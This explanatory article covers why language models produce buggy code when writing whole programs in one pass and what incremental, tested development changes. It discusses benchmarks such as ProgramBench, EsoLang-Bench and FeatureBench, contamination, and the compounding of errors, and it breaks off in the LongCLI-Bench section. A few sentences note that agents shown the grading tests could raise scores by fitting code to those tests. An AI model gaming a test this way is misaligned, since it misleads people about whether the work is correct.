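# Why language models write buggy, hard-to-read code for new tasks in one go, and what building feature by feature with tests changes

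## What does it mean for a model to write a program in one go?

A language model is a computer program that takes a piece of text and computes what text is likely to follow it. Developers train these models on very large collections of writing, including source code, the text that programmers write and a computer turns into a running program. A model can therefore answer a request in plain English with code. Sometimes the code works at once. When the program is large or resembles little in the training data, it often contains mistakes, and the person who asked for it has to search hundreds or thousands of unfamiliar lines to find them.

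One-shot generation means writing a complete program in one pass, without running or correcting it. In feature-by-feature development, the programmer or model adds one piece of behaviour at a time and checks the whole program before adding the next.

### One token at a time

Models write in tokens, short strings of characters such as `return` or `len`, which they pick from a fixed vocabulary. *The Alignment Problem in Constrained Code Generation* (2026) gives the usual formal definition. If $V$ is the vocabulary and $V^*$ the set of all finite sequences of tokens, a language model is a function

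$$M: V^* \to \Delta(V)$$

where $\Delta(V)$ is the set of probability distributions over the vocabulary. Given any beginning of a text, the function returns a probability for every token that might come next. The surrounding software draws one token from that distribution, adds it to the text, and calls the function again on the longer text. The loop stops when the draw produces a special token that marks the end.

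Multiplying the steps together gives the probability of a whole program, as *Exploring the Potential of Diffusion Large Language Models in Code Generation* (2025) sets out. For a request $R$ and a program made of the tokens $t_1$ to $t_L$, the product is

$$P(t_1 \mid R) \times P(t_2 \mid R, t_1) \times \cdots \times P(t_L \mid R, t_1, \dots, t_{L-1})$$

The upright bar means "given", so the second factor is the probability of the second token given the request and the first token. Each token's probability depends on everything the model has already written, including any mistakes. A model can learn from its training which code tends to work, but no factor in the product depends on running the program it is writing.

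Suppose the request is for a function that returns the median of a list of numbers, and the model writes this in the programming language Python:

```python
def median(numbers):
    ordered = sorted(numbers)
    return ordered[len(ordered) // 2]
```

The function sorts the numbers and returns the middle one. This is correct for three numbers, but the median of four is the average of the two central ones, and the function returns the larger of the two. Each token was a plausible continuation of the ones before it, but the last line should have handled lists of odd and even length differently. Once the model has completed that line, any code it adds below it in the same function will never run. The model can still write a second, correct `median` further down the file, since Python uses the later definition, but the unused first version will remain in the file and may confuse readers.

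*Beyond the Autoregressive Horizon* (2026), a survey of alternative designs for code models, calls this the "Sequential Dependency Trap". The model can look back at earlier tokens but cannot change them, so, according to the survey, later tokens have to build on the error, and the model may invent justifications for it. The survey slightly overstates the problem, because a model can write that it was mistaken and start again. Many current models also produce long working notes before the answer, in which they draft code and trace what it would do without running it. This catches some errors, but the trace is itself a prediction made by the same process that wrote the code.

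Writing code from left to right and never running it are separate limits. Diffusion language models, the main subject of the 2025 paper, can refine a text out of order, which is closer to how people program. But a diffusion model that never runs its code still can't observe what `median` returns for four numbers.

### Three ways of working

In one-shot generation the request goes in, the program comes out, and any running and correcting falls to somebody else.

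A coding agent is a language model that can edit files, run commands and read the results in a loop. The harness is the software that gives the model its tools, manages its memory and controls when the model runs again. The model writes a command as ordinary text, and the harness executes it and adds the output to the text the model continues from. The model still produces one token at a time, but some of the earlier tokens that the next one depends on now come from a running program. If the agent runs `median` on the list 1, 3, 5, 7 and gets 5 instead of 4, the wrong answer appears in its context, and a correction becomes a likely continuation.

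An agent needs no additional tools to build feature by feature with tests. It works in a fixed order: it chooses one piece of behaviour, writes the code and a test for it (in test-driven development, the test comes first), runs every test so far, and moves on only when they all pass. Without such a rule, an agent can run its code after every line, once at the end, or never.

An agent that can run commands may still write most of a program in one go. In *ProgramBench*, Yang, Lieret and colleagues (2026) gave agents a finished program and its documentation, but not its source code, and asked them to write a program that behaves the same way. GPT 5.4 wrote a median of at least 96% of its final code in a single turn, although it could run commands throughout. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, reports in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that agents finish tasks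 faster than people partly because they often write the code in one shot. Unless researchers recorded how an agent spent its turns, a comparison of "an agent" with "one-shot generation" may therefore compare two nearly identical methods.

### What a test checks

A unit test is a few lines of code that call one small part of a program with a known input and compare the result with the right answer. Here are two for the function above:

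```python
def test_odd_count():
    assert median([7, 1, 3]) == 3

def test_even_count():
    assert median([1, 3, 5, 7]) == 4
```

The word `assert` stops the test with an error if the statement after it is false. In the odd case, the sorted list is 1, 3, 7. Python counts positions from zero, so position 1 holds the number 3, and the test passes. In the even case, the function returns the number at position 2, which is 5. The right answer is 4, so the test fails. The function itself gave no error message, which makes this a silent failure, where the program runs but the result is wrong. Without `test_even_count`, the mistake would stay in place until somebody noticed a strange figure in a report.

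A test suite is a set of such checks, and the pass rate is the share that a program passes, here one out of two, or 50%. Hidden tests are tests that graders use and the model never sees. If the model had only `test_odd_count`, it would measure a pass rate of 100%, while a grader with both tests would measure 50%. Researchers hide tests so that a model cannot fit its code to the particular inputs in them. Yang and colleagues built their hidden tests by having an agent try the original programs on varied inputs and record what the programs did, which produced 248,853 tests for 200 tasks.

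Half the tests for `median` fail, but the share of wrong answers in real use depends on how often the lists have an even length. Yang and colleagues warn that the percentage of tests passed does not reliably track the percentage of working functionality, and that one failed test can point to a fundamental flaw, so they count a task as resolved only if every test passes. In May 2026 the best model they tested, Claude Opus 4.7, resolved none of the 200 tasks but passed at least 95% of the tests on 3% of them. Passing every test does not prove a program correct either. Neither test above uses an empty list, on which `median` crashes.

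Older results often use a different measure, pass@k. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021) introduced HumanEval, a set of hand-written programming problems, and counted an answer as correct if it passed the unit tests for its problem. Pass@k is the probability that at least one of $k$ attempts is correct. To estimate it, the researchers generated $n = 200$ attempts per problem, counted the $c$ correct ones, and computed

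$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - \binom{n-c}{k} \Big/ \binom{n}{k}$$

The fraction is the chance that $k$ attempts, drawn at random from the 200, are all wrong. Codex, an early OpenAI model for code, solved one of the 2021 paper's example problems in 17% of single attempts. That rate corresponds to 34 correct answers out of 200, for which the formula gives about an 85% chance that at least one of ten attempts is correct. The model is no better at the problem when it gets ten attempts. The score is higher because someone tests all ten and keeps one that passes. Only pass@1 describes one-shot generation, since a pass@10 score already includes some of the benefit of testing.

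### Where coding models stand in December 2026

Coding agents now often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. The usual measure is METR's 50% time horizon, the length of task, in hours of work for a human expert, that an agent has an even chance of completing. It has grown faster than informed people expected. In January 2026, when the best measured model, Claude Opus 4.5, had a horizon of about five hours, the researcher Ajeya Cotra forecast about 24 hours for the end of the year. Cotra (2026) wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that by March Opus 4.6 had reached roughly 12 hours, with a confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours, and that her forecast already looked much too conservative. In May METR added a notice that its tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours.

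METR published an update in November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the newest models, including GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of task models can finish doubles roughly every 3.6 months. In September, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) described a system that carries out well-defined research tasks, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

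Models do less well on everyday work. OpenAI estimated that its agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without human help in October, up from 23% in March, and 35% of four-to-eight-hour tasks, up from 13% (EconoTimes, *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task*, 2026). In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) found that none of six models met the standard that the research group Epoch AI sets for its own employees. Part of the difference is probably that METR's original tasks are self-contained and have success criteria that a computer can check, while much office work has neither property.

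So a score from early 2026 applies to the models available then. ProgramBench reported in May that no task was fully resolved. In June, *MirrorCode* (O'Connell, 2026) reported that AI can rebuild entire programs without access to the original source code, though it used a different set of tasks. METR's horizons also come from agents that can run the code they write, so they don't show how well the same models would do in a single pass.

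### Four claims that often travel together

People who complain that models write bad code for new projects, and who recommend small tested steps, usually make four claims, any of which could be true without the others: that novelty causes errors, that length causes errors, that the errors are hard to find, and that small tested steps reduce them.

Building in small, tested steps combines two practices, writing code in small pieces and running tests, and a model can do either without the other. An agent might write a whole program before running a full test suite, or a model might write one function after another and never run any of them. An experiment that compares one-shot generation with the full routine changes both practices at once, and usually also gives the model more attempts and computing time, so a better score can't be attributed to any one of these changes.

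The number of errors in a program doesn't determine how hard they are to find. The mistake in `median` is obvious in a three-line file, but in a program of three thousand lines, where the function's result is used to compute an average that is then plotted in a chart, the first visible symptom is a chart that looks slightly off. A program that crashes in five places, with a message each time, may well be easier to repair than a program with that one silent failure.

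Novelty and length are the hardest pair to separate, because a large new project tends to have both. A short function in a rarely used programming language is novel without being long, while the code for an ordinary online shop is long but resembles many examples in the training data. The tasks in ProgramBench are mostly long, but they come from public open-source projects, so a model may have seen the original code in training. To limit the use of remembered code, Yang and colleagues ran the benchmark again and required each model to write in a different programming language from the original. Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 scored lower, three GPT models each gained 4.2%, and the other models' scores hardly changed. Yang and colleagues suspect that the rule pushed some models towards a language in which they do better, in which case the second run did not isolate the effect of memory.

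## Do models fail on tasks unlike their training data?

A novel task is one with few or no close examples in a model's training data. To test whether novelty itself causes errors, researchers need tasks that are probably not in the training data but that the model could solve easily in a familiar form. The best-known coding benchmarks are unsuitable because their tasks may well be in the training data.

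### Test problems in the training data

HumanEval and MBPP, a similar set of short Python exercises, have both been public since 2021. People have since discussed, solved and reworded the problems all over the web, where model developers collect much of their training data. Developers try to remove test problems from that data, mostly by searching for matching text, but this misses reworded problems.

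In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) use the term "semantic duplicate" for a training example that looks different from a test problem but from which a model can learn what it needs to solve it. One MBPP problem asks for a function that flattens a nested list, turning `[1, [2, [3]]]` into `[1, 2, 3]`. In the training data of a model called Olmo 3, the researchers found a function that does the same job with different variable names and a different method, so the two pieces of code share very little text.

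The researchers chose Olmo 3 because its developers publish the training data, which most companies keep secret. They searched 1% of the text from the first and largest stage of training and all the text from the later stages, about 260 gigabytes in all. An embedding model converted each text into a list of numbers, with similar texts getting similar numbers, and the researchers used these lists to find the texts closest to each test problem. A language model then judged which of those texts were real duplicates. Every MBPP problem had at least one duplicate, as did 76% of the problems from Codeforces, a site for programming contests. The Codeforces share is probably too low, because they searched so little of the first stage. The most effective single filter they tried, a search for shared strings of 50 characters, removed 6.5% of the Codeforces duplicates and 0.3% of the MBPP ones.

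To measure the effect on scores, Spiesberger and colleagues trained Olmo 3 further on semantic duplicates of half the MBPP problems, then tested it on both halves. The model solved 46% of the problems before this training. Afterwards it solved 55% of those with duplicates and 54% of the others. Training on texts that were merely similar to test problems raised the score by two points. Each figure has a standard error of about 3.4 points, so the gain on problems without duplicates is uncertain. A second experiment gives firmer evidence of such a gain. The researchers estimated that about 4 in every 10,000 of Olmo's training examples are duplicates of any given MBPP problem, and reproduced that rate for a benchmark of reasoning puzzles. Three models trained this way scored 10 to 11 points higher on puzzles without duplicates than they did after the same training on clean data.

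They call a gain shallow if it extends to the rest of the same benchmark but not to related benchmarks. The puzzle gains were mostly shallow, but the coding gains weren't, because training on duplicates of MBPP also raised Olmo's HumanEval score from 55% to 67%. The model seems to have learned something about short Python functions in general. So a high score on a familiar benchmark may reflect real skill, but we can't tell from it how much of that skill would carry over to an unfamiliar task.

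### Easy problems in strange languages

One way around this is to keep the problems easy and change the programming language. *EsoLang-Bench* (Sharma and Chopra, March 2026) did this with 80 problems and five esoteric languages, which people invented as puzzles or jokes and don't use for real products. In Befunge-98, the code lies on a grid and execution can travel in four directions. Whitespace consists only of spaces, tabs and line breaks, Unlambda has functions but no variables, Shakespeare programs read like the script of a play, and Brainfuck has eight one-character commands. All five can in principle express any computation that Python can, but there is far less code in them to learn from. Sharma and Chopra counted about 685,000 GitHub projects labelled as Python, 2,028 as Brainfuck and 11 as Shakespeare.

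Here is a Python program that reads two digits, typed without a space, and prints their sum:

```python
a, b = input()
print(int(a) + int(b))
```

And here is a Brainfuck program for the same job:

```text
,>,[<+>-]++++++[<-------->-]<.
```

Brainfuck works on a long row of cells, each holding a small number, with a pointer marking the current cell. `>` and `<` move the pointer, `+` and `-` change the current cell by one, a comma reads a character and a full stop prints one. The commands between square brackets repeat until the current cell is zero. For the input 34, the program stores the character codes of the two digits, 51 and 52, and its first loop adds them to get 103. The second loop subtracts 8 six times, which leaves 55, the code for the character 7.

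For 75 the Python program prints 12, but the Brainfuck program prints `<`, the character with code 60. Printing 12 in Brainfuck would require more code to split the number into decimal digits and print them one by one. The benchmark's "Sum Two Integers" problem also includes negative numbers and numbers in the hundreds, and Sharma and Chopra place it in the easiest of their four levels.

They tested GPT-5.4 at its "xhigh" reasoning setting, o4-mini, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Qwen3-235B and Kimi K2.5. A problem counted as solved only if the model's program passed all six tests. In the simplest of the five prompting strategies, the model received the language's documentation and the problem, and wrote a program in one go. The second strategy added three solved examples. The other three allowed up to five rounds of correction based on results from an interpreter, the software that runs the code. In one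 of these, a second model also wrote a critique, and in another, a planner first wrote the method in pseudocode.

GPT-5.4 had the best result, solving 9 of 80 problems (11.2%) in Befunge-98 with interpreter feedback. Its best score in Brainfuck was 5 of 80. No model solved a problem above the easiest level in any language, or any problem in Whitespace. The three solved examples raised the average score by at most 0.8 percentage points, which could be due to chance. The low scores with feedback are more striking because the feedback included the input and expected output of every test, which were otherwise hidden.

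The original abstract of *EsoLang-Bench* compared this range of 0 to 11% with the 85 to 95% that leading models reach on HumanEval and MBPP. Those benchmarks differ in both the programming language and the problems, which the models may have seen in training. In a later version, Sharma and Chopra gave the models the same 80 problems in Python and JavaScript. GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro solved all of them in both languages, and Kimi K2.5 and Qwen3-235B solved 79, so the problems themselves do not explain the low scores.

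GPT-5.4 also failed in different ways in different languages. In Whitespace, Unlambda and Shakespeare, 70 to 100% of its one-shot attempts broke the rules of the language, so they never ran. In Brainfuck and Befunge-98 only 15 to 20% did, and more often the program ran but printed the wrong output. Typically the model had chosen a sensible method but moved the pointer one cell too far, or sent execution the wrong way at a junction.

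### Are these languages just hard for anyone?

Brainfuck's inventor wanted the smallest possible compiler and wasn't concerned with programmers' convenience. Even someone who had memorized the documentation would make mistakes when writing Brainfuck code. The scores might therefore be low mostly because the languages are awkward to use, and only slightly because they are unfamiliar to the models.

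Sharma and Chopra answer that AI has done well on much harder tasks, including olympiad mathematics and open research problems, so difficulty alone can't explain such low scores. This reply is weak because skill at mathematical proof doesn't make it easier to keep track of a pointer over thousands of characters. One of the researchers wrote working solutions to most of the problems from the documentation alone, but he could run his code as he went, while a model in the one-shot condition could not. The researchers have no scores for other human programmers, and they accept that only a controlled experiment, with an invented language and varying amounts of training on it, could separate the effect of difficulty from that of limited training data.

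A rare language that wasn't designed to be awkward makes a better test. Huawei released Cangjie, a general-purpose programming language, in June 2024, and there is little public code in it. In *Bridging the Knowledge Void*, Shen, Cheng and colleagues (2026) translated 155 of HumanEval's 164 problems into Cangjie. They first asked three models to solve the problems from memory. Then they gave the same models up to 15 turns with the official documentation and Cangjie's compiler, which translates code into a runnable form and rejects code that breaks the language's rules.

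| Model | Compiled, from memory | Correct, from memory | Compiled, with documentation and compiler | Correct, with documentation and compiler |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 5% | 3% | 71% | 63% |
| Qwen3-Max | 9% | 8% | 81% | 74% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 50% | 45% | 86% | 82% |

Most of the programs written from memory failed because they weren't valid Cangjie. A large majority of those that compiled were also correct, although they may have been for the easier problems. HumanEval's problems are familiar to models and only the language was new, so the models could probably work out what each program should do but not how to write it in Cangjie.

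Novelty therefore lowered scores substantially even in an ordinary language, but much of the loss was recoverable. Shen and colleagues also removed parts of the agent one at a time. Qwen3-Max fell from 74% to 54% when it could not run code, and also to 54% when it could run code but not search the documentation by meaning. The model needed both a source of facts about the language and a way to check its guesses. Even with the full agent, all three models scored below the usual 85 to 95% for HumanEval and MBPP.

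The effect also appears in languages with many more users. *The Best Programming Language for Tokenmaxxing* compares five recent models on problems of matched difficulty in Python, Java, Rust and OCaml, and reports large, consistent differences in how many tokens the agents used. In unfamiliar languages, the agents repeatedly wrote code that didn't compile, and sometimes wrote a first version in Python. They also revised solutions that already passed, and tended to check their code with inputs they had made up rather than the tests provided. Part of the effect of an unfamiliar language may therefore be extra work, which a pass rate doesn't measure. Agents also did worse in Rust on StaminaBench, another coding benchmark, while forcing them to change language in ProgramBench had mixed effects.

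### What agents did when they could run their code

In June 2026, Sharma, Thorat and Chopra ran a second trial with the esoteric languages, described in *Frontier Coding Agents Use Metaprogramming to Adapt to Unfamiliar Programming Languages*. They gave the same 80 problems to six coding agents. Each agent worked through all 80 in order and kept its files from one problem to the next. It could run its code as often as it liked on inputs it chose, and could submit up to three programs per problem. After each submission it learned how many of the six hidden tests the program had passed, but not what the tests contained. The researchers left out Unlambda because its interpreter was too slow.

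| Agent | Whitespace | Shakespeare | Befunge-98 | Brainfuck | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 98.8% | 99.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100% | 87.5% | 80.0% | 80.0% | 86.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 100% | 70.0% | 80.0% | 15.0% | 66.3% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 88.8% | 21.3% | 13.8% | 6.3% | 32.5% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 81.3% | 7.5% | 5.0% | 5.0% | 24.7% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 31.3% | 2.5% | 6.3% | 5.0% | 11.3% |

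The researchers ran everything three times, and no agent's score in any language varied by more than two problems across runs. The agents' scores differ far more than they do on familiar work. On SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real bug reports from popular Python projects, the same six models score between 73% and 80%. Someone choosing a model by that benchmark would expect Kimi K2.5 and GPT-5.4 to be about equally useful.

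GPT-5.4 failed one problem out of 320, so newer models have almost no room to improve on these four languages. Sharma and Chopra scheduled the benchmark's first refresh for 1 November 2026, with at least 40 new private problems. New problems are needed because the original 80 and their tests are now public and could end up in training data, as HumanEval's did.

### Programs that write programs

In Brainfuck and Befunge-98, the strongest agents mostly stopped writing code by hand and instead wrote Python programs that generated it, a technique called metaprogramming. On "Sum Two Integers", Opus 4.6 first wrote 1,884 characters of Brainfuck by hand, which failed the hidden tests. It then wrote a Python generator that produced 24,500 characters of Brainfuck, which passed all six.

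A generator helps because a Brainfuck cell has no name. To reach one, the programmer counts arrows from wherever the pointer happens to be, and one arrow too few sends every later command to the wrong cell. A few lines of Python can do the counting:

```python
class Brainfuck:
    def __init__(self):
        self.code = ""
        self.position = 0

    def go_to(self, cell):
        distance = cell - self.position
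        self.code += ">" * distance if distance > 0 else "<" * -distance
        self.position = cell

    def add(self, cell, amount):
        self.go_to(cell)
        self.code += "+" * amount
```

After `program = Brainfuck()`, the calls `program.add(3, 5)` and `program.add(1, 2)` produce `>>>+++++<<++`, which adds 5 to cell 3 and 2 to cell 1. The agents' generators had the same basic design but many more functions, including ones for copying a cell, testing whether it is zero, adding numbers digit by digit, and printing the result. When a program failed, the agent corrected the Python and generated the Brainfuck again. Files stayed in the folder, so functions written for one problem were still available for later ones.

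Sharma and colleagues tested how much this mattered by forbidding generators. In Brainfuck, Opus 4.6 dropped from 64 solved problems to 27, and GPT-5.4 from 79 to 29. With generators in JavaScript or Rust, GPT-5.4 did nearly as well as with Python, solving 77 and 79 problems, while Opus solved 63 and 55. The agents did better when they could work in a familiar language, even if it wasn't Python. But the drop may also reflect the loss of other tools, because the researchers enforced the ban by removing access to the shell, the command line through which an agent runs other programs. Without it, the agents also couldn't run small scripts to check a result, for example. The researchers report that the ban made little difference in Whitespace and Shakespeare.

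In Brainfuck, two of three weaker agents improved much more when given working code than when given written advice. The researchers first gave all three advice drawn from Opus's successful work, to test whether they had simply not thought of writing a generator. It told them to write a generator, build reusable parts, test locally, and correct the generator instead of its output. Sonnet 4.6 solved 12 Brainfuck problems with or without the advice, and GPT-5.4 mini went from 5 to 8. The researchers then added a small library of working Python code, with functions for assigning cells, doing decimal arithmetic and printing numbers, but no solutions to any problem. Sonnet rose to 64, level with Opus, and GPT-5.4 mini to 53. Haiku 4.5 reached only 7.

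Sonnet and GPT-5.4 mini evidently could use such tools but couldn't build them reliably. The library also makes the task less novel, because the agent now writes Python that calls unfamiliar functions. Code like that is very common in training data, and the functions already handle the hardest part of the strange language.

Running code more often helped only some of the agents. When the researchers limited each problem to 3, 5, 15 or 30 runs of the interpreter, Opus did better with a higher limit in both Brainfuck and Befunge-98, while Sonnet did so only in Befunge-98. Haiku stayed near zero even with unlimited runs. Opus solved the first 20 Befunge-98 problems with roughly half the tokens that Sonnet used, so its advantage didn't come from writing more. Error messages show an agent that something is wrong, but more of them help little if the agent has no workable way of building the program.

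### Why the two trials aren't a before and after

The best score rose from 11% in the March trial to 99.7% in the June trial, but the ability to run code was not new in June. Models in three of the March strategies received the results of running their code, for up to five rounds. They also saw the expected outputs, which the June agents did not. The June agents instead had unlimited runs, a shell, files that lasted from one problem to the next, and a commercial harness such as Claude Code or Codex. Any of these might account for part of the improvement.

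The models tested also changed. Opus 4.6, which scored 86.9%, has no earlier score because it wasn't tested in March. Only GPT-5.4 and Kimi K2.5 appear in both trials, and Kimi only by name, because the identifier listed for the June runs is that of Kimi K2 Thinking. In Brainfuck, GPT-5.4 went from 6.2% at best to 98.8%, and Kimi from zero to 5%. The rise for GPT-5.4 is much too large to be noise, and it shows that the March score was not a fixed limit on the model's ability. It doesn't show which of the new conditions made the difference. With generators banned, GPT-5.4 still solved 29 Brainfuck problems, compared with 5 in March, so generators were probably a large part of the change but not all of it.

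### How much novelty explains

Models fail on familiar material too. In *Where Do Large Language Models Fail on Competitive Programming?*, Jha and Jha (2026) gave GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.6 one attempt each at 315 Codeforces problems in Python, all published before the models' training ended. When asked to plan before writing, Sonnet 4.6 solved 91% of the easy problems, 70% of the medium ones and 29% of the hard ones. The true success rates may be lower, because each program was checked against at most three public test cases. About 70% of Sonnet's failures were programs that ran to the end but gave a wrong answer. Novelty can't be the main reason Sonnet solved fewer of the harder problems, since Python is as familiar to the models as any programming language and they may well have seen many of the problems in training.

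The two kinds of failure also differ in how visible they are. In Cangjie, the language's novelty mostly led to code that the compiler rejected with an error message, whereas a wrong answer to a Python contest problem produces no error message. Hidden mistakes in a new Python project are therefore more like Jha and Jha's results than the Cangjie ones.

The language experiments all use familiar problems in unfamiliar languages, because a language is easy to vary and its rarity is easy to estimate. But most new projects use a common language such as Python or JavaScript, and the unfamiliar part is the particular combination of things the program has to do. The results carry over best to a company's private programming language or an in-house library that no model has seen. They make it plausible that novelty also hurts when the program is unusual and the language is ordinary, but they don't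 measure by how much.

Results in unfamiliar programming languages also don't fully separate the effect of novelty from that of length, even though the problems are short. Adding two integers takes a line or two of Python, while the first Brainfuck program by Opus that passed the tests was 24,500 characters long. A skilled person could surely write a shorter one, but not in two lines. Some of the apparent difficulty with an unfamiliar language may therefore come from having to write a very long program without a mistake.

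## Why do mistakes pile up in long programs?

Writing a program takes many small decisions, such as what a function should return for an empty list or whether a loop should stop at the last item or the one before it. Even a model that gets nearly all of them right will make mistakes if the program is long enough.

### The arithmetic of many decisions

Suppose a program requires $n$ decisions, the model gets each one right with probability $p$, and a single wrong decision spoils the program. Suppose also that the decisions are independent, so that a mistake in one place makes a mistake elsewhere neither more nor less likely. Two decisions are then both right with probability $p \times p$, and the whole program is right with probability

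$$P = p^n$$

If each decision independently has a probability $p = 0.98$ of being correct, a program of 40 decisions is correct about 45% of the time, and one of 200 decisions about 2% of the time. The 98% is only an illustration, and there is no standard way to count the decisions in a program.

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, turn the formula around to find the longest task that a model completes with a given probability $s$:

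$$H_s = \frac{\ln s}{\ln p}$$

If mistakes are independent, a model that gets 98% of its decisions right has an even chance of making 34 in a row without a mistake. At 99% accuracy the number rises to 69, and at 99.5% to 138. Halving the error rate roughly doubles the size of program the model can manage, so an improvement from 98% to 99% matters much more for long programs than it appears to on a benchmark of short tasks.

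Now add a test after each decision. A decision can end up right in two ways: the model gets it right the first time, or it gets it wrong, a test catches the mistake (with probability $d$) and the model repairs it (with probability $r$). The chance of success per decision becomes

$$p' = p + (1 - p)\,d\,r$$

With $d = 0.9$ and $r = 0.8$, also invented for illustration, $p'$ is 0.9944.

| | 40 decisions | 200 decisions |
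|---|---|---|
| Without tests | 45% | 2% |
| With tests and repairs | 80% | 33% |

Since $d$ and $r$ are multiplied, a test suite that catches every mistake doesn't help a model that can't repair any. This may be why Haiku 4.5 stayed near zero in Brainfuck even when it could run its code without limit.

The formula doesn't depend on when the tests run. If a model could find and repair mistakes equally well in a finished program, testing once at the end would work as well as testing after every step. Testing early therefore helps only if mistakes become harder to catch or repair as untested code accumulates, or if the model builds more code on top of them.

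### What the arithmetic leaves out

Mistakes are not independent. If a model makes no mistakes in half of its programs, because they are of a kind it handles well, and gets 96% of decisions right in the other half, its average accuracy is 98%. It then completes about half of its 200-decision programs without a mistake, compared with 2% if every decision independently had a 98% chance of being right.

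In practice, failures cluster on particular tasks. METR reports that on tasks that take an expert 90 minutes to three hours, a GPT-5 agent always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. METR normally runs each task six times. If every attempt had a 50% chance of success, only about 3% of tasks would produce the same result all six times. Much of the failure therefore depends on the task, and trying again won't fix it.

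Some mistakes do no harm. The `median` function that fails on lists of even length works in a program that only uses lists of three items. Models also catch some mistakes in their working notes before they write the final code. For both reasons, $p^n$ underestimates the chance that the program works. But one mistake can cause others. If a model stores dates in the wrong format, every later function that reads them may be wrong too.

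### Does accuracy fall as the work goes on?

The formula also assumes that the model is as accurate at the end of a task as at the beginning. Sinha and colleagues tested this with a task that requires no planning or outside knowledge. They gave models a list of five-letter words, each with a whole number from −99 to 99, then named one word per turn. The model had to look up the word's number and add it to a running total. If the first word is `apple`, worth 15, and the second is `chair`, worth −40, the total is 15 after the first turn and −25 after the second.

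Single-turn accuracy measured only whether the model added the new number correctly to its previous total, even if that total was wrong, so an early mistake didn't count again on every later turn.

Researchers tested Qwen3 and Gemma 3 models with 4 to 32 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) and told them to answer without written reasoning. All but the two smallest models were nearly perfect on the first word. But even the best, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of reaching turn 15 without a mistake. Accuracy on each turn also fell as the task went on.

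This fall in accuracy could come from the growing length of the text or from the mistakes in it. To separate these causes, the researchers wrote artificial histories with a chosen share of wrong answers and measured accuracy at turn 100. Accuracy was lower than at the start even after a history with no mistakes, so length alone caused some of the fall. Accuracy fell further as the share of mistakes rose, an effect the researchers call self-conditioning. Much larger models, including Kimi K2 and DeepSeek-V3, were nearly perfect after an error-free history but still got worse after one with errors. This may be because training teaches a model to produce likely continuations, and after a series of wrong sums, another wrong sum is likely.

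Earlier mistakes did not make reasoning models, which write working notes before they answer, less accurate. The accuracy of Qwen3's reasoning versions at turn 100 stayed about the same even when every earlier answer was wrong. Sinha and colleagues suggest that this may be because these models have had further training that rewards correct answers, or because the software removes their old notes from the context, so they may work out each turn afresh. Removing earlier turns also reduced the effect of past mistakes on models without reasoning, which supports the second explanation. Asking those models to check their own answers did not fully solve the problem.

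The researchers also tested how many words models could add up at once with at least 80% accuracy. Without written reasoning, even the large models managed no more than six words. With it, GPT-5 reached 2,176, Claude Sonnet 4 reached 432 and Gemini 2.5 Pro reached 120. If the steps were independent, GPT-5's result would mean about one mistake in 10,000 steps.

These models are from 2025, and adding numbers is much simpler than programming. A model can add numbers in any order, while many parts of a program depend on earlier ones. But Sinha and colleagues also found self-conditioning in more realistic agent tasks, such as shopping on a simulated website. Many current models reason before they answer, which probably makes them less prone to it than the 2025 models that showed it. Reasoning doesn't remove a mistake already in a file, though, and later code still has to work with the faulty function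 until someone repairs it.

### Larger features in real projects

Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built *FeatureBench*, a set of 200 tasks from 24 open-source Python projects, to test agents on larger pieces of real software. For each task, they ran a project's tests, traced which functions the tests used, and removed the code for one feature. An agent then had to rewrite that feature, usually inside the remaining project and sometimes from scratch. For features in an existing project, the original code averages 790 lines in about 16 files, compared with 33 lines in about two files for the average fix in SWE-bench, a benchmark of real bug reports.

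In February 2026, Claude Opus 4.5 solved 11.0% of the tasks in FeatureBench, compared with 74.4% in SWE-bench Verified. GPT-5.1-Codex solved 12.5% of FeatureBench. Opus solved only 5.2% of the FeatureBench tasks from projects that are in both benchmarks, so the choice of projects doesn't explain the gap. Part of the gap comes from the scoring, which counts a task as solved only if every test passes. A FeatureBench task has about 63 tests for the new behaviour, compared with 9 in SWE-bench.

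Opus passed 43% of these tests on average. If each test passed or failed independently at that rate, almost no program would pass all 63. Opus still solved 11% of the tasks, which is another sign that mistakes cluster in particular tasks.

Opus's pass rate fell as the amount of code to write increased, but it hardly varied with the date when developers first added the feature's tests, which ranged from May 2022 to September 2025. If remembering the original code had helped much, older features should have been easier, because the model is more likely to have seen them in training. Length therefore seems to matter more than novelty in this benchmark. But age is only a rough measure of novelty, and longer features are also likely to be more complicated, so length may not be the only cause of the failures.

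Many of Opus's failures occurred where one part of the program connected to another. The most common error message was `NameError`, which Python gives when code uses an undefined name. The model often edited one file without adding what it needed from the others, or guessed how a function in another file worked instead of reading it. Mistakes like these contribute to a composition gap, the difference between how often single parts are correct and how often the assembled program is. Other researchers have measured this gap on Python classes.

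When agents could see the tests, GPT-5.1-Codex's score rose from 20% to 63% and Gemini 3 Pro's from 10% to 60% on a random sample of 30 tasks. This fits the formula, in which better detection and repair of mistakes raise the success rate of every step. But the agents could also learn from the tests exactly what the code should do, and because the same tests determined the score, they could raise it by fitting their code to those tests.

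### Where long runs break off

*LongCLI-Bench* (Feng, Sun and colleagues, 2026) divides long tasks into smaller steps to measure how far agents get. Its 20 tasks come from university assignments and everyday engineering work. An expert would need an average of more than 1,000 minutes (about 17 hours) per task, and the projects average more than 15,000 lines of code. The researchers first ran the candidate tasks with Codex and removed those it handled well, so the low scores partly reflect this selection.

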